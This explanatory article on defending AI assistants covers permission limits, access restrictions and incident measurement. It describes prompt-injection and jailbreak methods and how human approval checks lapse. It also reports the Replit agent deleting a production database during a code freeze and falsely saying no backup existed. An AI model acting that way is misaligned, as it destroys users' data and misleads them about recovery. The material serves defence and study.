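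CaMeL's guarantees also depend on the interpreter tracking the labels correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) showed that the interpreter can miss some of the ways a value depends on other data. Suppose a plan sets a delivery to "standard" and changes it to "express" only if the email contains the word "urgent". When the word is absent, the value stays "standard" and may keep its trusted label, even though it depended on the email. Multi-CaMeL has the same flaw. The error is in ordinary code, so programmers can correct it, but until they do, "guarantee" is too strong a word for the current software.

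CaMeL checks each action only when it is about to happen, so a plan can run for an hour before the interpreter refuses its last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) turns the plan into a simplified model of every path it could take and checks them all before any tool runs. The shop could require that no path issue a refund without first confirming the return. If a path breaks this rule, the software describes it to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. Because the check uses a simplified model, it can also reject some safe plans.

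### Schulhoff's objection to CaMeL

Schulhoff described CaMeL as a system that reads the user's request and grants only the permissions the task needs. If the user asks an assistant to summarise recent emails, it can read emails but not send them, so an injected instruction to forward them fails. He objected that this doesn't work when a task needs both permissions. If the user asks the assistant to read today's emails and forward the operational ones to a chief of staff, a hidden instruction could cause it to forward them to an attacker as well.

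On 10 February 2026, Schulhoff added a note that he had mischaracterised the original implementation and that this kind of attack does not work against it. In CaMeL, the plan would take the chief of staff's address from the user or a trusted contact list, and an injected email could not add a second recipient. The injected email might still influence which emails the quarantined model classifies as operational, so the chief of staff could receive the wrong ones.

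His objection is still a good one against the simpler system he described, which is closer to what many operators would build. The note also doesn't resolve his two other complaints, that most engineering teams lack the time or talent for such a design and that it can be hard to know in advance which permissions a task will need. CaMeL failed some tasks because it had to plan ahead, which supports the second complaint.

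### The Replit database

Permission limits also help when there is no attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's programming agent. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. The freeze existed only as an instruction from Lemkin, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data.

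heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit was using the same database for previews, testing and production, meaning the version that real users depend on. The agent's replies claimed that no backup existed and that nobody could reverse the deletion. Both claims were false, and a backup was available. The application was a demonstration, though it contained real data, and Lemkin said he lost about 100 hours of work.

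Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it "should never be possible", according to NDTV. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones. It also promised a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code. Replit's *Production databases* now says that the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while a published application uses its own production database.

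Separating the databases was a much better response than a more emphatic instruction would have been. A filter against injected text would not have helped either, because nobody had injected any. If the agent misunderstands an instruction now, it can destroy only test data. It can still write faulty code that deletes real records after the user publishes it, so the user needs to keep backups and test the code before publishing it.

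Anthropic has had the same problem as Replit. Its internal log of misbehaviour by its own agents includes an attempt to change the structure of a production database. The company attributes such cases to agents taking more initiative than the user intended.

### Approval by habit

Requiring human approval for every consequential action keeps all the tools available and puts a responsible person in charge, but it is less safe than it seems because people who see many harmless requests stop reading them. Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode, and 97 per cent, according to the company's post of August 2026.

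Those rates prove little by themselves, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session and about 5 per cent after testers had seen at least 50 requests.

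Anthropic ran the study to justify replacing these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and might have taken more care with their own files. The fall over a session may partly reflect the fact that people who click through quickly see more requests, and so account for more of the later responses. Even so, stopping one dangerous action in seven is weak protection. Willison, who is sceptical of Anthropic's other claims, accepts that constant requests for approval do not produce safe behaviour.

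People do read some requests. In Claude Code, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed and 3 per cent of individual actions. They may have rejected many of the plans as poor solutions rather than dangerous ones, but they had clearly looked at them. The shop would probably do better to ask its staff about five unusual refunds a day than about all 200. Fixed rules could approve small refunds once the warehouse has recorded the returned item, and send large or odd ones to a person.

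The approval screen should also leave out the assistant's account of why the refund is deserved, so that staff aren't swayed by it. Ordinary code should fill the screen with the amount, the customer and the warehouse record. Anthropic takes the same precaution with its automatic check, hiding the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead to a bad decision.

### What an assistant can do within its limits

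An assistant that is allowed to send email can send a harmful one even if its recipients are restricted. Suppose the shop's software sends replies only to the address on the order. An attacker who knows another customer's order number could include it in an email with a hidden instruction telling the assistant to demand an extra delivery fee. The software would send that demand to the customer from the shop's real address, even though the limit worked as designed. The shop could reduce this risk by replying only when the sender has logged in as the owner of the order.

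CaMeL has a similar gap, because its labels can record that a message contains text from an untrusted source and that the recipient is allowed to read it, but not whether the text is true. A policy could block every message that draws on a customer's email, but that would also stop the assistant from sending most of its replies to customers.

Permission limits don't prevent the insults in the red team's report. They can block a refund that the shop's real policy doesn't allow, but by then the assistant has already promised it, and the customer may expect the shop to keep that promise.

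## What restricting users and features achieves

A programmer may need days to add a permission limit, and a supplier may need months to retrain a model. In the meantime, the shop can restrict who uses its assistant or switch off part of it. It can do this within minutes of reading the red team's report, before anyone understands how the attack works. But most of the people it turns away will be ordinary customers.

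### The range of restrictions

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes what a developer can do when it discovers a danger after releasing a model. The paper focuses on catastrophic risks from the most capable models, but a shop could use most of the responses it lists. The table gives its five groups of responses, with an invented example of each.

| Group | Some measures on the list | What the shop could do |
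|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on users | Block certain people or groups; admit only approved ones | Answer only customers who have logged in |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications | Accept ten emails a day from each customer |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Reset sessions, shorten the text the model can take in, filter output | Switch off refunds |
| Limits on uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, limit tools | Use the assistant only for delivery questions |
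| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power or destroy it | Have staff answer the email |

Output filters and tool limits restrict the model more than they restrict its users, but O'Brien and colleagues include them because a developer can combine them with the other measures.

A quota mainly delays an attacker. Suppose a malicious email works 1 per cent of the time and each try is independent. An attacker limited to ten emails a day has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding on the first day and an even chance by the end of a week. A second account would halve that time. The quota is therefore much more useful if somebody reads the logs during that week.

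Restricting particular users requires knowing who they are. According to Neowin, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives verified developers more useful help with security work than other users get. Age limits are often much weaker. When Common Sense Media (2026) tested Grok with accounts representing teenagers, the website did not check ages, and the mobile app asked users to state their age, so teenagers could get past the limit by lying.

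O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to prepare restrictions before they need them. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company discovers that people are misusing its model and brings back an hourly limit on prompts, exempting emergency services and energy companies that it approved in advance. Preparation matters more as customers depend more on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had built anything on them.

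### Bing Chat's five-turn limit

In Microsoft's early tests of Bing Chat in February 2023, sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or push it away from its intended tone, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days*. Some testers had chatted for two hours.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of five turns a session and 50 a day, where a turn is one question and one answer. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the old conversation. The session limit ended every conversation before it was long enough to go wrong, so Microsoft did not have to predict which ones would. The daily limit did not have this effect because it did not shorten individual conversations.

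Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The second figure is a poor guide to who lost out. If Microsoft counted questions and answers separately, 50 messages is 25 turns, so the figure leaves out everyone who wanted between six and 24 turns.

Many users asked for longer chats. Within days, Microsoft raised the limit to six turns and attributed the original cap to "a handful of cases", in a blog post that TipRanks quotes. It later allowed ten turns and then 15, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. By then the limit had reached the length at which Microsoft first saw problems, so the company had either improved the chatbot in other ways or decided to tolerate some odd answers. Its announcement of the cap gave no failure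 rate, so readers cannot judge the size of the improvement.

### Grok's image tools

xAI faced a much more serious problem in January 2026. Users of X could ask Grok's public account to alter photographs of real people, and from late December large numbers asked it to undress women and children. Grok then posted the results publicly.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. It estimates that at least 41 per cent were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the sexualised share at 65 per cent, but its count also included images of men and children.

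On 8 and 9 January, X stopped everyone except paying subscribers from asking Grok's account for images. Conger and colleagues say that this significantly reduced the number of images. The non-profit group AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22 per cent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If verified users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the number of images would have fallen by 78 per cent. But the paywall did not stop subscribers who were already abusing the tool.

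The restriction also covered only one way of reaching Grok. CNN (2026) reported that any X user could still alter a picture with an "edit image" button, and that Grok's own website still made images for free, so abusers could avoid paying by using either one.

X announced a second restriction on 14 January. According to TechSpot, X said that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) compares images from before and after the first restriction. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how Reuters reporters tested the separate Grok chatbot with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. The table shows both sets of results.

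| Where | Dates | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's account on X | 25 December to 1 January | Sampled images showing people in minimal attire | About half |
| Grok's account on X | 13 to 14 January | The same | Below 10% |
| Grok chatbot | 14 to 16 January | Reporters' requests that produced sexualised images | 45 of 55 |
| Grok chatbot | 27 to 28 January | The same | 29 of 43 |

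The paywall probably does not explain the fall on X. Removing most users would reduce the number of images, but it would change the share in minimal attire only if paying users asked for different things. More likely, the share fell because X had changed what Grok would draw shortly before announcing the change. Restricting the feature rather than its users therefore seems to have lowered the share, although Conger and colleagues found that Grok still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

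The chatbot's results are much worse. It fulfilled 67 per cent of such requests, down from 82 per cent, and with so few tries the drop could be chance. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's chatbots refused identical or nearly identical requests, so abusers' easiest alternative to Grok on X was to use Grok elsewhere. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations on 19 January and found that an overwhelming majority involved nudity or sexual activity. Months later, WIRED still found sexualised deepfakes of famous women made with Grok's image generator, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

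The best argument for xAI's paywall on image editing is that payment records help to identify offenders. The British charity Refuge accepts that the paywall may improve traceability and slightly reduce the volume of abuse, but calls it "the monetisation of abuse" and points out that few cases of intimate image abuse end in conviction. The paywall also took the tool away from non-paying users with harmless uses, such as brightening a holiday photograph, while leaving it available to paying abusers for several more days. xAI would have done better to switch off the editing of real people everywhere until it had a working block, because the harm to the people pictured was severe and hard to undo, and few users would have suffered much from waiting.

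### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later, after the US government issued an export-control order barring foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers.

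The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic says less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested, including two of OpenAI's, could also write the exploit.

If that is right, the suspension kept this particular ability from almost nobody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, and it made the comparison with other models itself. The government also had to act before anyone knew how far the method extended. But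 investigators could have compared the model with weaker ones in a day or two, and the order lasted 18 days.

Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. That figure applies only to that technique. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day.

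Some disruption continued after the suspension ended. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine programming, and the software passes these to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This disrupts users far less than losing Fable 5 altogether.

Security teams using Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, had the best reason to complain. Anthropic had given it only to trusted partners for defensive work, and Amazon's report concerned the safeguards on Fable 5. The partners lost access anyway, and some US organisations regained it only after government approval on 26 June. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could at least have kept serving customers the order did not cover.

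### GPT-6 Astra's cyber features

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra before releasing it, which avoids taking away something that customers already depend on. TechRadar's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that GPT-5.6 similarly went first to a small group of vetted partners, at the government's request. OpenAI has also restricted its own staff, describing in a July 2026 post how it paused internal use of a model built for long tasks because of incidents, then restored limited access with monitoring.

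OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert tests Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Rewording a prompt would not remove that ability, and OpenAI wanted defenders to have it. OpenAI therefore limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first and planned to expand access later through Daybreak, its defensive security programme.

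The general release of Astra can review code for security flaws and patch them, but it refuses more advanced requests such as writing a demonstration exploit, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

This restriction is less complete than Microsoft's cap or the suspension of Fable 5. The public can still use Astra, so OpenAI has to recognise forbidden requests and refuse them. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring should catch some of the rest, but the access limit works only as well as these safeguards do. The limit does let OpenAI make the safeguards stricter for the public, because defenders who need more access can apply for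 it.

OpenAI accepts that its precautions will hinder some legitimate defensive work. They may also stop tasks unrelated to security, especially when an agent runs for a long time. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that agencies and businesses will lose help repairing vulnerabilities while attackers increasingly use AI. A hospital's small security team, for example, might need Astra's advanced features as much as a large bank does but be less likely to be among the first testers.

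Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has a financial reason to widen access because it regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. It is unclear whether the limit has prevented any attacks. It has been in place only since September 2026, and a month without attacks would be little evidence that it works.

### Where excluded users go

A restriction prevents less harm when the people it excludes can get the same thing elsewhere. If 80 per cent of abusers move to another product that serves them equally well, the restriction prevents at most 20 per cent of the abuse but still burdens every legitimate user. Before restricting access to an ability, a developer should check whether weaker or rival models already have it.

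O'Brien and colleagues say that their measures are largely unenforceable once a developer has published an open model, because anyone with a copy can run it without the developer's permission. An operator that builds on an open model can still restrict its own application. The shop could require a login whichever model it used, and a stranger without a login could not get the shop's customer records from another chatbot.

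O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can also break legitimate customers' applications and send those customers to competitors that are less careful about safety. They suggest regulation or shared industry standards so that companies do not suffer for being cautious. An operator can reduce the damage by arranging a fallback in advance, which for the shop means keeping enough staff who know how to answer the email.

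### Which findings justify a restriction

After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many different harmful tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The scale is still a proposal, but it gives a sensible explanation of why Grok's images warranted immediate action and Amazon's finding did not justify a worldwide suspension. Grok produced the images from simple requests that rival chatbots refused, and millions of people could see how to make them. Amazon's method, by Anthropic's account, enabled nothing that other models could not already do.

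The scale leaves out the price of the restriction itself and the time until something better is ready. Both matter to the shop, whose five findings call for different decisions:

- Anybody can misuse the order lookup by typing a number, so the shop should switch it off immediately and leave it off until a programmer adds the missing check. Customers will have to ask staff for delivery dates for a day or so.
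- The assistant can send order data to a stranger. Until the software controls where replies go, the assistant should only draft them and staff should send them.
- The password in the system prompt calls for no restriction, because changing it is just as quick.
- The assistant invents refund terms. The shop can pass refund questions to staff while it connects the assistant to the current policy.
- The assistant can be coaxed into insults. Blocking a customer who keeps doing this is reasonable, but requiring everyone to log in because of it would be excessive.

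Each restriction needs an owner and a test that must pass before it is lifted. Otherwise the shop may leave customers without a feature long after the repair, or restore it because they complain. The shop can restore the lookup as soon as the check passes its test with two accounts. It should restore automatic replies more gradually, as Microsoft did with longer conversations. It should start with delivery questions and read the logs before adding refunds.

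## Whether incidents fall after the fixes

The shop can restore a feature once its fix passes a test, but its goal is to have fewer leaked orders and wrongful refunds. A lower attack success rate should prevent some of them. The number of incidents counted can still rise, because it also depends on how many people attack the assistant, how much customers use it, what it can access and whether anyone reports the failures.

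### From a success rate to a number of incidents

The simplest way to combine these factors is to multiply them:

*R* = *N* × *a* × *s* × *h* × *r*

*N* is the number of emails the assistant reads in a year, *a* is the share of them that are attacks, and *s* is the share of attacks that succeed. A share *h* of the successful attacks do real harm and count as incidents. People notice and record a share *r* of the incidents, and *R* is the number recorded.

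Suppose the shop improves its filter and halves attacks' success rate. In the same year, its email volume doubles, attacks become twice as common, and the assistant gains access to more customer data, so a successful attack is more likely to do harm.

| | Before the fix | A year later, with the fix | A year later, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Share that are attacks | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
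| Attack success rate | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Share of successes that do harm | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Incidents | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Share recorded | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Recorded incidents | 2 | 6 | 12 |

Incidents triple even though the fix worked. A manager who compared the two years might remove the filter as useless, although it prevented 15 incidents. The shop cannot observe the numbers in the last column, so it would have to estimate them from similar shops that did not install the filter.

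Conversely, a useless fix will seem to have worked if attackers lose interest in the shop. A change in *r* can also mislead. ReversingLabs, a security vendor, quotes Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, who would rather have systems that detect failures quickly and pinpoint their cause than add more controls. A shop that took his advice would probably record more incidents in the first year, because its staff would notice leaks they used to miss.

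Some failures happen without an attacker, when a customer asks an ordinary question. Suppose 5 per cent of the 2 million emails ask about refunds, the assistant answers one in 500 of these wrongly, and a quarter of the misinformed customers rely on the answer. That makes 50 incidents, more than three times as many as the attacks cause, even though one attack in 20 succeeds.

### What OWASP found in 7,714 records

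Practitioners' votes alone decided the earlier editions of OWASP's list. For the 2026 edition, the project also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers to sort the records, 6,639 of which (86 per cent) contained enough detail. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs this was the first time in three years that OWASP had enough data to influence its decisions.

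The votes still carried three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project leaders chose this weighting because the list is "a consensus product" and one noisy year of data should not overturn practitioners' judgement. The table shows four risks for which coverage of the list compares the votes with the incident data.

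| Risk | Votes and incidents compared | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First in the vote; outside the top ten on incidents alone | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Close agreement | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | Close agreement | 6 | 3 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom of the vote; near the top on incidents | 9 | 7 |

Invicti describes the gap for misinformation as the widest on the list. Mend.io concludes that the most expensive failures involve no attacker, but the ranking does not establish that, because a frequent kind of failure may cost little each time. The ranking does suggest that practitioners think too much about attackers and too little about ordinary wrong answers, such as the shop's invented refund policy.

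A risk's rank on the list is also a poor estimate of how often it occurs. Prompt injection ranked first on the measure weighted at three-quarters and eleventh or lower on the one weighted at one-quarter, so a weighted average of its ranks would be at least 3.5. A risk that ranked second on both would have averaged 2 and placed above it. OWASP must have combined the evidence in some other way, perhaps by using scores instead of ranks.

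Another difficulty is what OWASP counts as an incident. An entry in a vulnerability database describes a software flaw that a researcher may have reported before anybody exploited it, so it is more like a red-team finding than a failure in real use, whereas an entry in a database of harms describes something that happened to somebody. A total that combines the two cannot show how many people prompt injection has hurt.

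### What vulnerability databases leave out

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 GitHub security advisories, which are public notices of flaws in open-source software. The advisories were published between January 2025 and January 2026 and mentioned components related to language models. The researchers removed those for unrelated packages and randomly sampled 100 of the rest. Two people independently labelled each one with the risks on OWASP's 2025 list.

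Supply-chain problems appeared in 44 advisories, excessive agency in 20 and prompt injection in 18. Sensitive information disclosure and unbounded consumption each appeared in 17. Misinformation and system prompt leakage appeared in none. Shifat and colleagues suggest that the zeros may reflect what people report to GitHub rather than the absence of these risks.

That is surely right for misinformation. Developers file advisories when a package has a flaw that users need to patch, and a model's wrong answer gives them no patch to announce. Misinformation's high rank in OWASP's data must therefore come mostly from the database of harms. If OWASP had included more records from that database and fewer advisories, misinformation would probably have ranked even higher.

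More surprisingly, prompt injection came third in this sample, whereas OWASP's incident data would have put it outside the top ten. The sample is small and covers only one database, but how people apply labels could also explain much of the difference. Shifat and colleagues allowed several labels for each advisory, and at least ten of the 18 injection cases had more than one. A classifier limited to one label might choose excessive agency or improper output handling for a case in which injected text led the model to run a command.

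Each advisory has a standard code for the flaw in the program, such as code injection, but no field for whether a language model was involved. For example, one advisory in the study correctly gives the code for code injection but has no field to record that the attack went through a prompt template. A person has to work this out from the description, so Shifat and colleagues had to label the advisories by hand.

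GitHub's advisories cover packages that other people install, so they also leave out applications that only one company runs. If the shop's own assistant sent an order to a stranger, for example, nobody would file an advisory.

### Whether defences explain the low count

OWASP attributes the scarcity of recorded prompt injections to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's report: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." Invicti goes further and tells readers that low counts mean the defences are working.

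OWASP ranks prompt injection first and takes the low count of incidents as a sign of how hard people are working to prevent it. That may be right. Many operators have installed filters and permission limits, and most real attackers may be less persistent than the researchers who defeat such filters in tests. But this reasoning would keep prompt injection in first place whatever the count, because a high one would have been taken as confirmation that it was the main danger.

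The explanation also has to account for sensitive information disclosure. Practitioners ranked it second, so they presumably work hard to prevent it, yet it appears in the incident data about as often as their votes would suggest. It would be odd if effort had nearly eliminated the attack that specialists consider unsolvable but made so little difference to leaks. Cobalt's clients also leave most of their serious language-model findings unresolved, which suggests that the industry does not have the problem under control.

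Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. If so, attacks should be succeeding against models more often, which makes the defence effect harder to believe. OWASP could reply that permission limits now make those successes harmless, which would lower *h* instead of *s*. That would support the case for containment, and operators could check it by counting the harmful requests that their software blocked after an injection had succeeded.

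There are at least three other explanations. Victims may not notice or report injections, databases may list them under other headings, or few people may be attacking so far, which is close to Schulhoff's view. The table shows which data would support each explanation.

| Explanation | Factor in the formula | What the data would show |
|---|---|---|
| Defences work | *s* or *h* | Many attempts in operators' logs, and far more incidents at operators with weak defences |
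| Victims do not notice or report | *r* | Many more injections in private records than in public ones, and a jump in the count when reporting becomes compulsory |
| Databases use other headings | *r* | More injections when people reread the same records and allow several labels |
| Few people attack | *a* | Few attempts in anybody's logs, and few incidents even at operators with weak defences |

The most useful data would be the number of attempted attacks per million messages, the defences in place and the outcome of each attempt. A collection of recorded incidents cannot provide this because it omits failed attempts. Operators could pool the data through an industry body without publishing the text of any attack. One operator could also run a decoy assistant with invented customer records and no defences. If hardly anybody attacked it in a year, a shortage of attackers would become a much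 more likely explanation, although operators would learn nothing about attackers who choose particular companies.

Labelling has the most direct evidence, since Shifat and colleagues found prompt injection in nearly a fifth of their sample once they read the descriptions. Under-reporting is plausible because an employee whose assistant forwards a file without being asked may never find out. New laws may not help much. Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* that a European reporting duty began on 11 September 2026 but has a different target. The defence effect may well account for some of the gap too, but an operator should not treat the low count as evidence that its own defences work.

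### What companies say in surveys

A survey can capture incidents that never enter a public database. In the survey that Emerald Research carried out and Cobalt included in its 2026 report, 20 per cent of organisations said they had experienced a security incident involving a language model in the past year, 18 per cent were unsure and 19 per cent preferred not to answer. These figures come from TechIntelPro's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in Last Year* (2026), which reprints Cobalt's press release.

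That leaves about 43 per cent who presumably said no. The true share with an incident could therefore be anywhere from 20 per cent, if nobody in the other two groups had one, to 57 per cent, if they all did. About 32 per cent of those who gave a definite answer reported an incident. People who refuse to answer may be more likely to have had one, but some companies forbid their staff to discuss security with anyone.

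The uncertainty also makes it hard to compare one year with the next. If half of the unsure organisations found an incident in their logs, the headline figure would rise from 20 to 29 per cent with no change in what attackers did. The release does not give the number of respondents or define an incident, so a rude reply might count the same as a leak of medical records. The same report's data from more than 2,700 organisations come from Cobalt's penetration tests, not from the survey.

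Answers may also depend on who completes the survey. Elsewhere in the survey, 57 per cent of senior executives believed their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing security findings, but only 15 per cent of the practitioners who do the work agreed. Executives and engineers at the same company might disagree just as much about whether it had an incident.

Surveys of companies that have had a breach (an incident in which outsiders got at data or systems) have a different problem, which is that they leave out companies that had none. Suppose that 90 per cent of companies with a breach of an AI system lacked proper access controls for it. That figure is little evidence for access controls without the same figure for companies that had no breach. If 90 per cent of those also lacked the controls, the comparison gives no sign that controls make a difference. If only 45 per cent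 did, the odds of a breach are 11 times as high without controls as with them. Even then, companies with good access controls probably do other things well, so the controls might account for only part of the difference.

### What real misuse looks like

The success rate in the formula is for real attacks, while a red team measures the rate for attacks its testers chose. The two rates can differ widely even if the application doesn't change. Suppose a filter lets through 2 per cent of elaborate attacks and 30 per cent of simple ones, in which the attacker just claims to have permission. A test list with nine elaborate attacks for every simple one gives an average of 4.8 per cent. If four out of five real attackers use the simple attack, the rate in use is 24.4 per cent.

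Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, provides some evidence about what real attackers do. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected the prompt logs and other files that malicious users of AI tools had left behind, including on machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. In most cases the user claimed to have permission, for example by saying that he owned the equipment, and the model complied. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or trickery.

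The models sometimes objected or refused. One user, who appeared to control nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions, wanted software for flooding websites with traffic. The model objected repeatedly, but only after it had written the basic tools. Other models refused to test a company's systems without proof of authorisation, such as a link to a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. One user who was refused switched to an uncensored model, which did the work, so a refusal that a red team would have counted as a success prevented little harm.

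Getting a model to comply does not guarantee the attacker a result either. One user had a model try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and the surviving log contains no successful login. Another had a model build a bulk mail system, but Gmail began limiting the messages because of a configuration fault. A red team would record both as successful jailbreaks. Both count towards *s* in the formula, but they may add far fewer incidents than the user intended, or none. Talos found that skilled users got far more out of the models than novices did.

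These logs are not a representative sample of attackers. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers had accidentally exposed them online, so the logs probably under-represent careful people, who are more likely to use elaborate methods. Talos says "most" without giving the number of users or attempts. It also had difficulty telling criminals from legitimate security testers, and a tester who truthfully claims permission has not jailbroken anything.

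*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from the model developer Anthropic, has a different bias because the company can report only on people it caught. It presents case studies of malicious operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. A user who disguised his purpose well enough would be missing from these cases, and if he also protected his logs, he would be missing from Talos's.

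Both collections are also about people misusing a general-purpose assistant, whereas the shop is concerned with attacks on its own application. Someone who hides an instruction in an email to the shop has no reason to leave a prompt log on his own computer. Talos's results therefore apply mainly to the insults coaxed out of the shop's application and hardly at all to the email with hidden instructions.

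Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* argues from the Talos logs that test suites favour clever attacks because such attacks are interesting. The company, which sells help with AI projects, does not say how many test suites it examined. Its advice is easy to follow, though. Before trying anything elaborate, the shop's testers should politely ask for an order's details, then ask again after a refusal. They could pose as a customer's husband, a courier or the shop's own manager.

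### How to find out whether a fix prevents incidents

OWASP's records, Cobalt's survey and Talos's logs do not compare similar operators with and without a particular fix. Counts of Grok's images before and after X restricted the feature come closer to such a comparison because they measure harm in real use, but they have no comparison group, and X changed several things within a week.

A better study would introduce a fix to comparable applications at different times. Suppose a software company runs email assistants for 100 shops and has developed a new filter against injected instructions. Since it could not install and check the filter everywhere on the same day, it could add ten shops a month in random order and compare the shops that have the filter with those still waiting. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial and use it when they want every clinic to receive a treatment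 eventually.

The comparison within each month deals with the problem in the shop's table. If attacks double across the whole industry, they should double on average both in shops that have the filter and in shops still waiting for it. Suppose incidents rise from 10 to 12 in the shops that receive the filter and from 10 to 20 in an equal number of waiting shops. Without the filter, the first group would also have risen to 20, so its 12 incidents are 40 per cent fewer than it would have had, even though its count rose.

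The company would have to settle several things before it began:

- The definition of an incident. "The assistant sent order data to somebody other than the customer on the order" is clear enough for two people to apply in the same way. "A security problem with the AI" is not.
- The method of counting. Every shop needs the same logging from the start, and the people who classify the incidents should not know which shops have the filter. Otherwise a shop that installs the filter and starts reading its logs in the same week will seem to get worse.
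- A check on what the counting misses. The company could plant some harmless fake incidents in the logs and see what share the reviewers find, which gives an estimate of *r*.
- The number of attempts and the cost to customers. As in a retest, the company should check that the assistant still does its ordinary work.

Such a study must be large because incidents are rare. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the filter halves the number of incidents, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, the company would need to see roughly 50 incidents without the filter and 25 with it. If an unprotected shop has one incident a year, that would take about 100 shops for a year, half of them with the filter. The real number would be higher because one attacker may hit many shops at once, and such incidents are less informative than independent ones. A single shop comparing its own incidents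 before and after adding the filter would need about 100 years of records.

So only a supplier with many customers, or an industry body, could run the study. Because suppliers have an interest in a favourable result, they should publish their definitions and planned analysis before they collect data. They should also track the total number of incidents across all shops, since attackers who fail at a protected shop may move on to an unprotected one, which would make the filter look more effective than it is.

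A permission limit can make the study safer and faster. The company could use ordinary code in all 100 shops to hold any reply that would send order data to the wrong address and pass it to staff. Each held reply is a near miss. Near misses should be much more common than leaks that customers notice, so the company could learn sooner whether the filter reduces them. No shop would have to leak data while waiting for the filter.

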